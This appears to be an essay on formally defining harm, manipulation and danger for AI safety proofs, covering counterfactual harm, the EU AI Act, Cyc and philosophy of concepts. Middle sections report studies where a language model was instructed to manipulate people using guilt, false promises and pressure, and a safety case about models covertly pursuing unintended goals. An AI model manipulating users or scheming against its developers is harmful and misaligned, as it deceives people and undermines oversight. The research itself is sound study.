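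The default is perhaps the most contentious input. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he could reasonably expect in the United States, but not in much of Europe. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may just have different defaults. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default and regard this flexibility as a feature of their definition. Richens and colleagues similarly call the ability to choose the comparison "a feature rather than a fault".

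More recent papers use other baselines. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) compares an AI system's decision with a baseline decision and uses the system's own internal causal model to calculate the harm. The result is the harm that model predicts, which may differ from the harm the system causes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with one that is worse on average, and counts the people for whom the first action turns out worse.

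The flexibility can help people in a courtroom or a hospital see what they disagree about, but it is less helpful in a proof. A theorem that a system's expected harm is below some limit has to fix one causal model, one utility function and one default, and it gives no assurance to anyone who rejects any of them. The claim that these are the right inputs is a bridge premise. For a chatbot, the default could be a refusal, a typical answer or whatever the user would have found elsewhere, and the same answer might be harmful compared with one of these and harmless compared with another.

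### Can data supply the causal model?

Some statisticians argue that in most cases experiments cannot establish even the causal model, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider a drug with which 49% of patients recover, compared with 21% without it. The drug may harm nobody, if everyone who would have recovered without it also recovers with it. Or it may prevent all of these people from recovering and cure a different 49%. A trial would give the same results either way, so it shows only that the drug harms between 0% and 21% of patients.

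The same calculation gives each of the two treatments a range of 0 to 0.2. The figures of 0 and 0.1 therefore come from the assumptions in the causal model, not from the recovery rates. For example, if only non-robust patients had the allergy, treatment 2 would cause no harm, and if only robust patients had it, the harm would be 0.2. Measuring more about each patient can narrow the range, but according to Dawid and Senn, the range shrinks to a single number only if, for every type of patient, the outcome is certain either with treatment or without it.

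Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened to a patient. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces this doubt to a long-running dispute between Dawid and Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models. Pearl holds that we can turn any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one by adding unobserved variables, and Dawid disagrees.

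Dawid and Senn's ethical objection is simpler. A doctor who always chooses the treatment with the higher recovery rate will save the most patients, so a rule that ever recommends another treatment will lead to more deaths. That is true, but the objection assumes that only the number of recoveries matters. Someone who thinks it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one might accept slightly fewer recoveries. *Quantifying Harm* notes that setting λ to zero gives Dawid and Senn's rule.

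Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, offer an alternative that trials can measure. Their "interventionist" definition counts a treatment as harmful if patients with the same relevant characteristics have lower expected utility with it than without it. They argue that this fits medical ethics better, because doctors who choose either of two equally effective treatments meet the standard of care, even if some patients would have done better on the other one. But the definition doesn't capture the distinction that motivated Richens and colleagues, since it rates treatments 1 and 2 the same. It also still needs a utility function and something to compare the treatment with.

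The most recent criticism concerns consistency. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three hypothetical options for tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

- With no treatment, one sixth of patients get outcome 1 and the rest get outcome 4.
- With strong antibiotics, half get outcome 2 and half get outcome 5.
- With weak antibiotics, five sixths get outcome 3 and the rest get outcome 6.

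At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the new one helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore end up with one that harms most patients compared with no treatment.

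This is a serious problem for definitions that count only how many people are worse off. It doesn't affect Richens and colleagues' formula in the same way, because that formula also measures how much worse off they are. Under their rule, an agent with λ of zero or more leaves the default only if doing so raises expected utility, so a series of such switches can't lead back to its starting point, even if the default changes each time.

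Richens and colleagues accept that the true causal model is often unknown, and suggest using the largest amount of harm consistent with the data. A proof could use this upper bound without assuming a particular causal model, although it would still need a utility function and a default. But the bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so it can no longer be used to choose between them.

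## What makes instructions harmful, a message manipulative or a situation dangerous?

Even if everyone accepted one of these definitions of harm, along with its causal model, utility function and default, we still could not use it to classify a set of instructions, a message or a situation. Instructions do harm only through what readers do with them. A message can manipulate people without harming them, and a situation can be dangerous even if no harm results.

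### Harmful instructions

A note saying "The spare key is under the blue flowerpot" helps a neighbour who has agreed to feed the cat, but it would also help a burglar. The words are the same in both cases, so no function of the text alone can classify the note as harmless for the neighbour and harmful for the burglar.

To classify the note, we need to know who reads it, whether it tells them anything new, and what they do next. Suppose we already have a number for how much harm each action does. We could then write the expected harm of a text y as:

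> H(y) = Σ P(r) × [P(a | r, y) − P(a | r, y₀)] × h(r, a),

where the sum runs over every possible reader r and every action a. P(r) is the probability that r is the person reading the text. P(a | r, y) is the probability that this reader takes action a after reading it, and h(r, a) is the harm that the action does. The symbol y₀ stands for whatever the reader would have seen instead, so it is another default.

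Suppose a burglary counts as one unit of harm, and a burglar outside the house would get in 90% of the time with the note and 30% without it. Giving him the note adds 0.6 units of expected harm, and giving it to an honest neighbour adds none. If the owner posts the note on a website where one visitor in 10,000 is a burglar from the area, the expected harm is 0.00006 units per visitor, or 0.06 for 1,000 visitors. These numbers are invented, but any real calculation would need estimates of the same quantities.

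The developer of a chatbot doesn't know P(r), because a prompt usually doesn't identify the person who typed it. A proof could avoid this problem by requiring the expected harm to be low for every possible reader, but this would rule out the note about the key and much useful information about medicines, tools and locks. Averaging over likely readers seems more reasonable, but the proof would then depend on an estimate of who uses the chatbot, which could be out of date within a month.

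The choice of y₀ also matters. If three chatbots would all have told the burglar about the key, the formula gives each answer a harm of zero. This is the problem of pre-emption again. If we follow Beckers and colleagues and hold fixed that the burglar did not ask the other two, then the answer he received did contribute to the burglary. But by the same reasoning, repeating something found in every library could be as harmful as revealing a secret.

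Harm can also come from a combination of texts. A note that gives a hiding place is useless to a burglar without the address, but the burglar could get the address from one answer and the hiding place from another.

Sometimes the reader is the person at risk. In its 2025 guidelines on practices the EU's AI Act prohibits, the European Commission describes a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets some of them to exercise excessively, without rest or water, which might give one of them a heart attack. A less extreme training plan could suit an athlete but injure someone with a weak heart.

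### Manipulative messages

Suppose someone asks a gym's chatbot about membership and it replies, "Only two days left at this price. Everyone else in your running club has already joined." Both statements are true. Is the message manipulative?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) divides most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three groups. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that it is "hidden influence", which works in a way that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. The gym's message is probably not manipulative on this account, since anyone can see what it is for. But people commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, and these are also hard to miss. A broader version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which wrongly includes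 things like dressing up for a job interview.

The second group treats manipulation as trickery. A manipulator gets someone to hold a false belief, feel an inappropriate emotion or pay too much attention to something that matters little. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, but also criticises it. The gym's statements are true, so the question is whether they lead the reader to give too much weight to what their clubmates have done. The fact that the others have joined is a good reason to join for someone who runs for the company, but not for someone who prefers to train alone. If the gym had invented the deadline, the same words would be a trick.

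Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whether the belief or emotion must actually be faulty or the manipulator must regard it as faulty. The second requirement is hard to apply to a chatbot that may have no opinion on the matter.

The third group treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. This account fits nagging and emotional blackmail, and it probably covers the gym's message, which makes waiting more expensive and refusing a little awkward. But any temporary discount makes waiting more expensive, even one that isn't manipulative. Most philosophers in this group claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

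Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account", from 2025, is that both get people to make mistakes. Trickery gets them to adopt a faulty mental state, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. The gym's message would then be manipulative if it got people to join when they thought they shouldn't. But pressure may not always work like this, since someone who gives in to nagging may have sensibly decided that peace and quiet is worth it.

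Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions could define manipulation. Cohen thinks influences lie on a continuum, with no clear boundary between manipulative and non-manipulative ones. If he is right, we could still write a predicate Manipulative(y), but we would have to choose where to draw the boundary.

### Can we formalise the parts?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Two of these four components already have formal definitions.

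The definition of an incentive uses a diagram of causes and effects that includes the system's decisions and the quantity its training rewards. The system has an incentive to influence something if a path leads from its decisions, through that thing, to the reward. If a gym trains its chatbot to maximise sign-ups, one such path runs through the customer's beliefs. But a chatbot that honestly explained the prices would have the same incentive, so an incentive is not enough for manipulation. It isn't necessary either, because an untrained system could produce a manipulative message by chance.

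Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of intent by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a system intends an action if it performs the action, has an alternative, and expects no alternative to be better. To apply this definition, we need to know what the system expects and values, which nobody can read directly from a language model.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether they are aware of it, but people may be mistaken, and the question may prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, we might compare people's beliefs before and after they use the system. But beliefs change anyway, often for the better, so Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing people's beliefs after using the system with those they would have had without it. That comparison again requires a causal model and a default.

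Manipulation isn't always clearly harmful. For example, a friend might guilt-trip someone into seeing a doctor. A definition of harm therefore can't replace a definition of manipulation, and a proof that a chatbot never harms anyone would not show that it never manipulates anyone.

### The legal definition

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibition applies to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, if three further conditions hold:

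- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and legislators later added manipulative and deceptive ones. They also added the word "effect", so a company can break the law without intending to change anyone's behaviour. The European Commission says that the prohibition can apply even when people know that a system is trying to influence them, if they can't resist.

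The gym's message is almost certainly legal, because joining a gym rarely does anyone significant harm. Recital 29 of the Act also says that common and legitimate advertising practices should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. So a message can be manipulative on a philosophical account and still fall well outside the prohibition.

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. Nor does it define "significant harm", a term Denemark (2025) calls ambiguous in *Regulating the Unseen*. The Commission's guidelines describe manipulative techniques as aiming to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice. For significant harm, the guidelines list factors to consider, including severity, the number of people affected, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm is reversible. They give no weights for these factors and call for case-by-case assessment.

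Authorities must usually consider the effect on an "average" individual in the group that the system targets. The idea comes from EU consumer law, where courts use their own judgement to decide how the average consumer would typically react, rather than treating that consumer as a statistical concept. This can work in law because a court can hear the facts of each case and decide what the words mean, but a formal definition can't rely on that kind of judgement.

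### How laboratories measure manipulation

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model for manipulation and released the first results in 2025. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes all nine experiments, which involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in a particular direction. One version of the model's instructions required it to use specific manipulative techniques. The other included the goal but prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing information. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their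 payment.

The researchers measured how often the model used any of eight "manipulative cues", such as appeals to guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. In the conversations about public policy, a second language model judged whether these cues were present. The researchers also measured how often people changed their beliefs or acted as the model urged.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when its instructions called for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Both did better than the cards on three of the four measures. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their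 surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt with people who were already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure attempts at manipulation separately from their effects. A proof that a model rarely uses the eight cues would therefore establish little about how far it changes people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues also treat every attempt, even a failed one, as a harm because it disrespects a person's ability to reason. Article 5 would not cover an attempt that was unlikely to do significant harm.

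Neither measurement quite captures manipulation. The researchers call the second one "persuasive efficacy", because someone who changed their mind may simply have heard a good argument. For ethical reasons, the experiments also could not really harm participants. Going by the cues, the gym's message would probably count as pressure to conform. It would count as false urgency only if the gym had invented the deadline, which a judge who sees only the conversation can't know.

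*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a different definition, in which an AI system manipulates users if it covertly steers them towards an objective that is hidden from them. Its researchers also look at changes in belief to measure the effect. Under this definition, a system with a secret goal could manipulate people using only good arguments, while an open guilt trip would not count as manipulation.

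### Dangerous situations

Safety engineers have standard definitions for concepts related to danger. Many international safety standards take theirs from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for the committees that write them. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from intolerable risk.

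For example, a wet floor is a hazard. When someone walks across it, the situation is hazardous, and the harm might be a broken wrist. If we multiply probability by severity, as Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, does, we can write:

> Dangerous(s) is true if Σ P(h | s) × severity(h) > t,

where s is the situation, the sum runs over every possible harm h, and t is the highest risk we are willing to tolerate.

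This definition is formal only once someone supplies the probabilities, the severities, the threshold and the list of harms. Suppose the floor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a broken wrist and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a fatal fall. If a broken wrist has a severity of 10 and death has a severity of 1,000, each contributes 0.01 to the risk. If death has a severity of 10,000 instead, the fatal fall contributes ten times as much as the broken wrist.

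Setting the threshold is also a value judgement. Habli describes the acceptability of risk as a social rather than a technical notion, and argues that the people affected should help decide which risks are acceptable.

The list of harms depends on the words "injury" and "damage", which the guide leaves to ordinary usage. A surgeon's incision is an injury, and Habli treats it as an intended harm that the expected benefit may justify. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an incision that leaves the patient better off overall isn't a harm. Engineers can usually ignore this disagreement because they work on a specific product with a known use, and nobody disputes that a crash or a fire is harmful.

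Habli says that developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context. Without one, there is no situation s for which to estimate the probabilities.

### When is harm severe?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the safety case never defines "severe harm".

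Another DeepMind paper describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", a description that relies on the word "harm" itself. The paper adds that deciding whether a harm is severe "is the purview of society", not DeepMind. It is reasonable for a company not to want to decide this for everyone, but society hasn't chosen a threshold, so the reviewers argue that DeepMind must say what scale of harm its argument covers. DeepMind could do so without claiming that its threshold is the right one.

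The reviewers chose their own threshold for severe harm: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They then looked for counterexamples to one of DeepMind's premises, that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. They found two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

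The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' financial threshold, so by their definition only the CrowdStrike accident was severe. If "severe" means significant harm to humanity, perhaps neither accident was. Whether DeepMind's premise has a counterexample therefore depends on a threshold for severity, which the safety case doesn't give.

### The widening of "safety"

A definition can also become outdated. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has expanded as people have applied it to AI. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts related to harm tend to broaden over time. "Bullying", for example, once referred to repeated, intentional aggression by children against less powerful children. It now includes single incidents, unintentional acts and the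 behaviour of adults at work.

Fearnley and Habli start from the traditional engineering definition of safety, which focuses on health, property and the environment. They find that the term has expanded to include new kinds of harm, such as algorithmic discrimination, damage to democracy and the loss of human control over AI, and milder ones, such as anxiety and emotional dependence on chatbots. The old definition already covers human extinction, since extinction would harm human health. But they point out that worries about existential risk also include the loss of human agency, which the old definition leaves out.

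They don't say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. It helps by pushing developers to state which harms their safety cases cover, but it also creates conflict within the field. After an international summit on AI safety in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

A proof can avoid this problem by naming the harms it covers. A theorem that a robot will never hit anyone with more than a certain force remains true even if the meaning of "safe" changes. But if a company advertises the robot as "provably safe", its customers may come to expect more than the theorem establishes.

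### Defining one of the newer harms

In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) try to define "erasure", a harm that traditional safety engineering never considered. Erasure happens when language hides or plays down people, their identities or their history. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.

In one of their examples, a program summarises a news article about a police shooting and writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". To decide whether this is erasure, someone has to specify six things:

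- the target, which here is the officers' role in the death;
- the object of analysis, which is the summary;
- the background conditions, meaning a pattern that we don't want to repeat, such as the media's tendency to play down police violence;
- the base knowledge that the summary should reflect, which is the original article;
- a better alternative, such as "police officers shot and killed him";
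- the de-emphasis, meaning the way in which the summary makes the target less prominent than the alternative does.

If the article itself didn't say who fired, leaving that out of the summary would not count as erasure. The definition makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Someone who thinks the media exaggerate police violence would choose different background conditions and might prefer the original summary.

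Liu and colleagues also reviewed nine earlier papers on erasure and found that they rarely state what a better output would be. One of these, by Schwöbel and colleagues, measures "geographic erasure" by comparing two numbers for each country: the probability that a language model completes "I am from" with the country's name, and the country's share of the world's English speakers. A computer can calculate both numbers exactly, but Liu and colleagues ask why they should match, and whether a mismatch would show the erasure of the country or of the English speakers who live there.

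## What happened when symbolic AI wrote common-sense concepts by hand?

Some AI researchers tried to write everyday knowledge in logic. Their approach, called symbolic AI, uses explicit rules about symbols such as Bird or Car, whereas machine learning relies on examples. They mostly wanted programs that could reason, not specifications for safety proofs, but they still had to express ordinary concepts in a formal language. Some of them worked on this for decades, so their experience is good evidence about whether effort alone can produce definitions.

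In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would store facts as logical sentences and deduce what to do from them. In his example, someone is at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The stored facts are that the desk and the car are at home, that the home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. The program would deduce that the person should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

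The premises leave out many conditions. The car may have a flat battery, or someone may have lost the keys. McCarthy later called this the "qualification problem". Crossing a river in a rowing boat, for example, requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and however many conditions we list, someone can think of another.

Patrick Hayes thought researchers were working on too small a scale. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" (1978) proposed formalising most of what ordinary people know about the physical world. Everyday concepts depend on each other. We can't say much about a cup without mentioning containers, or about containers without "inside", "support" and "spill". Hayes therefore wanted researchers to write large clusters of axioms together.

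Patrick Hayes formalized the common-sense understanding of liquids, which are hard to describe because they have no fixed shape and can merge or divide. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later noted that siphons are impossible in a naive physics of liquids, because ordinary people find them counterintuitive. A faithful account of common sense can therefore be wrong about the world, which is a drawback if we want to use it in a safety proof.

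McCarthy agreed with the general direction of Hayes's manifesto in 1978. But in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he called it "on the wrong track" because it described everything in terms of tubes of space and time, which he considered needlessly cumbersome for most everyday reasoning. Later researchers mostly chose "microworlds", each covering a small range of phenomena. *Pouring Liquids* (Davis 2010) presents a theory of how liquid flows around slowly moving solid objects, and uses it to prove that someone can pour liquid from one container to another. The proof requires this whole theory, though its conclusion is obvious to a small child.

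### How exceptions multiply

The standard example in this literature is a bird. Suppose we write:

> for every x, if Bird(x) then Flies(x).

If we add that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins are birds that don't fly, we get a contradiction. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so a program could prove any statement.

We could list penguins, ostriches and kiwis as exceptions to the rule that birds fly. But newly hatched chicks, birds with broken wings and dead birds don't fly either. Some of the exceptions have exceptions of their own, since a bird may fly again once its broken wing heals.

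Even with a complete list of exceptions, we could not conclude that Tweety flies if we knew only that Tweety is a bird. We would first have to prove that Tweety isn't a penguin, isn't injured, and so on. People draw the conclusion anyway and withdraw it if they learn more.

Classical logic can't do this because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Around 1980, several researchers developed non-monotonic logics, in which it can. Raymond Reiter's version, default logic, has rules such as:

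> if x is a bird, and it is consistent with everything we know that x flies, conclude that x flies.

This rule describes a typical bird and isn't a statistical claim. Most voters may prefer one candidate, but we wouldn't assume that a particular voter does. McCarthy's version, circumscription, uses a predicate for abnormality:

> for every x, if Bird(x) and not Abnormal(x), then Flies(x).

We then assume that as few things as possible are abnormal.

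These logics made it possible to reason without a complete list of exceptions, but defaults can conflict. In a well-known example, Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Default logic allows either conclusion about whether he was a pacifist.

In 1986, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a more troubling case, known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man. We have a rule that firing a loaded gun at someone kills him, and a default that things stay as they are. The man should obviously die, which is one exception to the default, since he was alive before. But if the gun became unloaded during the wait, he would survive, and that is also one exception. The logic therefore doesn't favour the obvious answer.

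Researchers found several solutions. One was to assume that exceptions happen as late as possible, which keeps the gun loaded. But if someone parks a car and finds it missing two days later, the same assumption implies that it disappeared at the last possible moment.

We could still use defaults to build a formal definition. For example, Harmful(y) could be true whenever a fixed set of default rules, applied to a fixed description of the text y, yields the conclusion "harmful". If the rules also specify which default takes priority in a conflict, the definition gives an answer in every case. But as the shooting problem shows, rules that each look sensible can together give an answer that nobody intended.

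### When every property can be overridden

Many programs in the 1970s and 1980s stored knowledge as descriptions of typical objects. An entry for "elephant" might list four legs, a trunk and grey skin, and a programmer could cancel any of these for a particular elephant, such as one with three legs.

Brachman (1985) argued in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation* that this convenience had a serious drawback. The title comes from a joke: what is big and grey, has a trunk and lives in the trees? An elephant (I lied about the trees). If we can cancel every property, we can enter a teapot as an elephant without legs, a trunk or grey skin. We can use the entry for "elephant" to predict the features of something we already know is an elephant, but not to determine whether something is one.

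Brachman also argued, more technically, that such systems can't represent composite descriptions, whose meaning depends on their parts and how the parts fit together. For example, "triangle" means a polygon with three sides. If "three sides" is only a default, a four-sided polygon could be an unusual triangle, and we can't prove anything about triangles in general.

The same would be true of harm. A rule that instructions for making a poison are typically harmful lets a program guess reasonably, but a theorem that a model never outputs harmful text needs a condition for harm that has no exceptions.

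McDermott went further in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He had helped invent non-monotonic logic, but he now argued that the project of writing down common sense in logic rested on the false assumption that most everyday reasoning is deduction. If we see wet umbrellas in a hallway, for example, we conclude that it is raining because rain is a good explanation for them. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), Jon Doyle, who had developed one of the non-monotonic logics with McDermott, largely agreed.

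This is a strong objection to logic as a theory of thinking, but less so to a formal definition of harm. A specification only has to give the right answers, whether or not it describes how people think, and a verifier does work by deduction. McDermott's argument matters more for checking whether a set of axioms is right. McCarthy had suggested to Hayes that the desired conclusions should follow from the axioms, but people have to supply those conclusions from their own judgement, and they can only supply a finite number.

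### Forty years of Cyc

The largest attempt to write common sense by hand is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. He planned to have people enter enough basic knowledge for the program to learn the rest by reading. In 1986, he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

Lenat (1995) gives examples of what Cyc contains. You have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Authors rarely write such things down, because readers already know them.

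Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how the staff wrote new entries. The staff took a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked what readers need to know to understand it, in this case that horses have heads and barns don't. They then generalised this as far as they could, perhaps to "animals have heads", and added that nothing has two heads, that two horses don't share a head, and that a horse keeps the same head all its life. They checked each rule by hand, and a software tool flagged any conflict with existing rules.

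Cyc's developers spent four decades and 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of assertions by hand. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the total at about 30 million and the cost at $200 million, or almost $7 per assertion.

Nearly all of these assertions are true only by default. Lenat and Marcus mention hydras and rare animals born with two heads, and say that there can also be "exceptions to the exceptions". For example, teachers typically sit down a lot, but gym teachers don't, though a gym teacher recovering from an injury might. Even the rule that everyone has an older biological mother must have exceptions, or there would have been infinitely many people. Their examples of absolute truths are the spelling of "misspell", the sums of whole numbers, and the rules of chess. People set the spelling and the rules of chess, and mathematicians have defined numbers exactly.

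Lenat and Marcus put the word "proof" in quotation marks because the premises are defaults. In one of their examples, Cyc deduces that a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling, using rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". Each step is logically valid, but the result is only a strong argument, since some parents don't smile. When arguments conflict, Cyc chooses between them using further rules, such as preferring the more specific one. In another of their examples, the premises (not census figures) are that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc favours the conclusion that Fred from Vitoria speaks Basque.

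Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which it used as a last resort. The developers noticed that more than a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached it, so they switched it off. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. Cyc instead reasons with more than 1,100 specialised programs, each suited to a particular kind of problem.

Lenat and Marcus say that a trustworthy AI should follow principles such as not lying and not causing emotional or physical harm, but that these principles are often complicated and conflict with each other. For instance, a doctor who snaps a dislocated shoulder back into place causes pain. Lenat and Marcus expect that people will never agree on one set of principles, and suggest separate versions for different contexts. Cyc already divides its knowledge this way, so "there are Jedi" can be true in Star Wars and false in the real world.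 Anyone writing a proof about harm would have to choose a context, and the theorem would hold only for that context's version of harm.

### Did Cyc succeed?

Lenat and Marcus consider Cyc a success in several respects. It often produces arguments of a hundred steps within seconds, and it can show every step and the source of every rule, which language models can't reliably do. They admit that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough. Lenat said in 2019 that a project for the Cleveland Clinic had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that Cyc already had 95% of the assertions it used to answer the clinic's questions. If so, much of Cyc's general knowledge was reusable.

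Cyc also had commercial uses. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it identified a possible case of insider dealing from an organisational chart showing that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The rule is useful to an investigator, who can check the lead, but it would be a poor premise for a proof because it is false of most passengers on a train.

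Critics of Cyc have mostly been harsh. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Davis and Gary Marcus, who are much more sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc and that outsiders could hardly tell what it had achieved. (Marcus later wrote the 2023 paper with Lenat.) In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), Wolfram calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he never managed to use it himself.

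More recent assessments of Cyc are no more favorable. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside its company as lukewarm, and suggests this may be because the system is closed. Yuxi Liu concludes that Cyc failed, since the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

That breakthrough was general intelligence, which is much harder to achieve than a usable definition, so Cyc could fall short of it and still contain a good definition of a table. Cyc also can't show that exact definitions are impossible, because its staff weren't really trying to write them. But they had good reason to write rules without exceptions wherever they could, since such rules are easier to reason with, and after 2,000 person-years they still relied on defaults for almost everything.

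### Do everyday concepts have definitions?

Perhaps there were no exact definitions to find. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Chess has a winner, but there is no winner when a child throws a ball against a wall. Many games require skill, though some are pure luck. He concluded that games share only "family resemblances". Some members of a family may have the same nose and others the same walk, without any one feature being common to them all.

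The philosopher Bernard Suits disagreed, and in 1978 defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, could drop the ball in the hole by hand. The definition is impressive, but it isn't clear what obstacle ring-a-ring o' roses has. "Voluntary" and "unnecessary" are also about as hard to formalise as "game".

Psychologists looked for evidence in how people use categories. In experiments published in 1975, Eleanor Rosch asked students to rate how well items fitted their idea of a category. They rated robins as much better examples of birds than penguins, and chairs as much better examples of furniture than telephones. In another study that year, Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of 20 items in each of six categories, such as fruit and vehicles. Few attributes applied to every item in a category, and the items people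 considered typical shared more attributes with the rest of their category.

These results don't show that a concept lacks a definition. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people also rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though "odd number" has an exact definition and the participants knew it.

Disagreement over borderline cases is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to define a concept as a predicate. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked 30 people whether various items belonged to various categories, and later asked them again. About half said that a stroke is a disease, and about a third changed their answer the second time. A predicate Disease(x) must be either true or false of a stroke, but there may be no correct answer for it to match.

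*Against Definitions* (1980), by Jerry Fodor, Merrill Garrett and colleagues, argued that people don't understand words through definitions. Linguists often defined "kill" as "cause to die". If people understood the word that way, "John killed Mary" would have a hidden structure in which Mary dies, and this structure should affect how closely related people judge the words in the sentence to be. The experiments found no such effect. Fodor had also pointed out that the two phrases aren't interchangeable. Someone can cause a man to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday, but it sounds wrong to say that they killed him on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday.

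The experiments are about how people understand words, and a definition can be correct even if nobody uses it to understand the word. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. But water has a chemical structure to discover, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for harm.

### Where handwritten definitions work

Some handwritten vocabularies have been very successful. SNOMED CT, a system of medical terms that hospitals in many countries use in patient records, has more than 350,000 concepts, many of them defined exactly in a restricted form of logic. For example, appendicitis is defined as a disorder whose site is the appendix and whose form is inflammation. Software can deduce from this that appendicitis is an inflammatory disorder of the digestive system, and can sort the entire vocabulary quickly.

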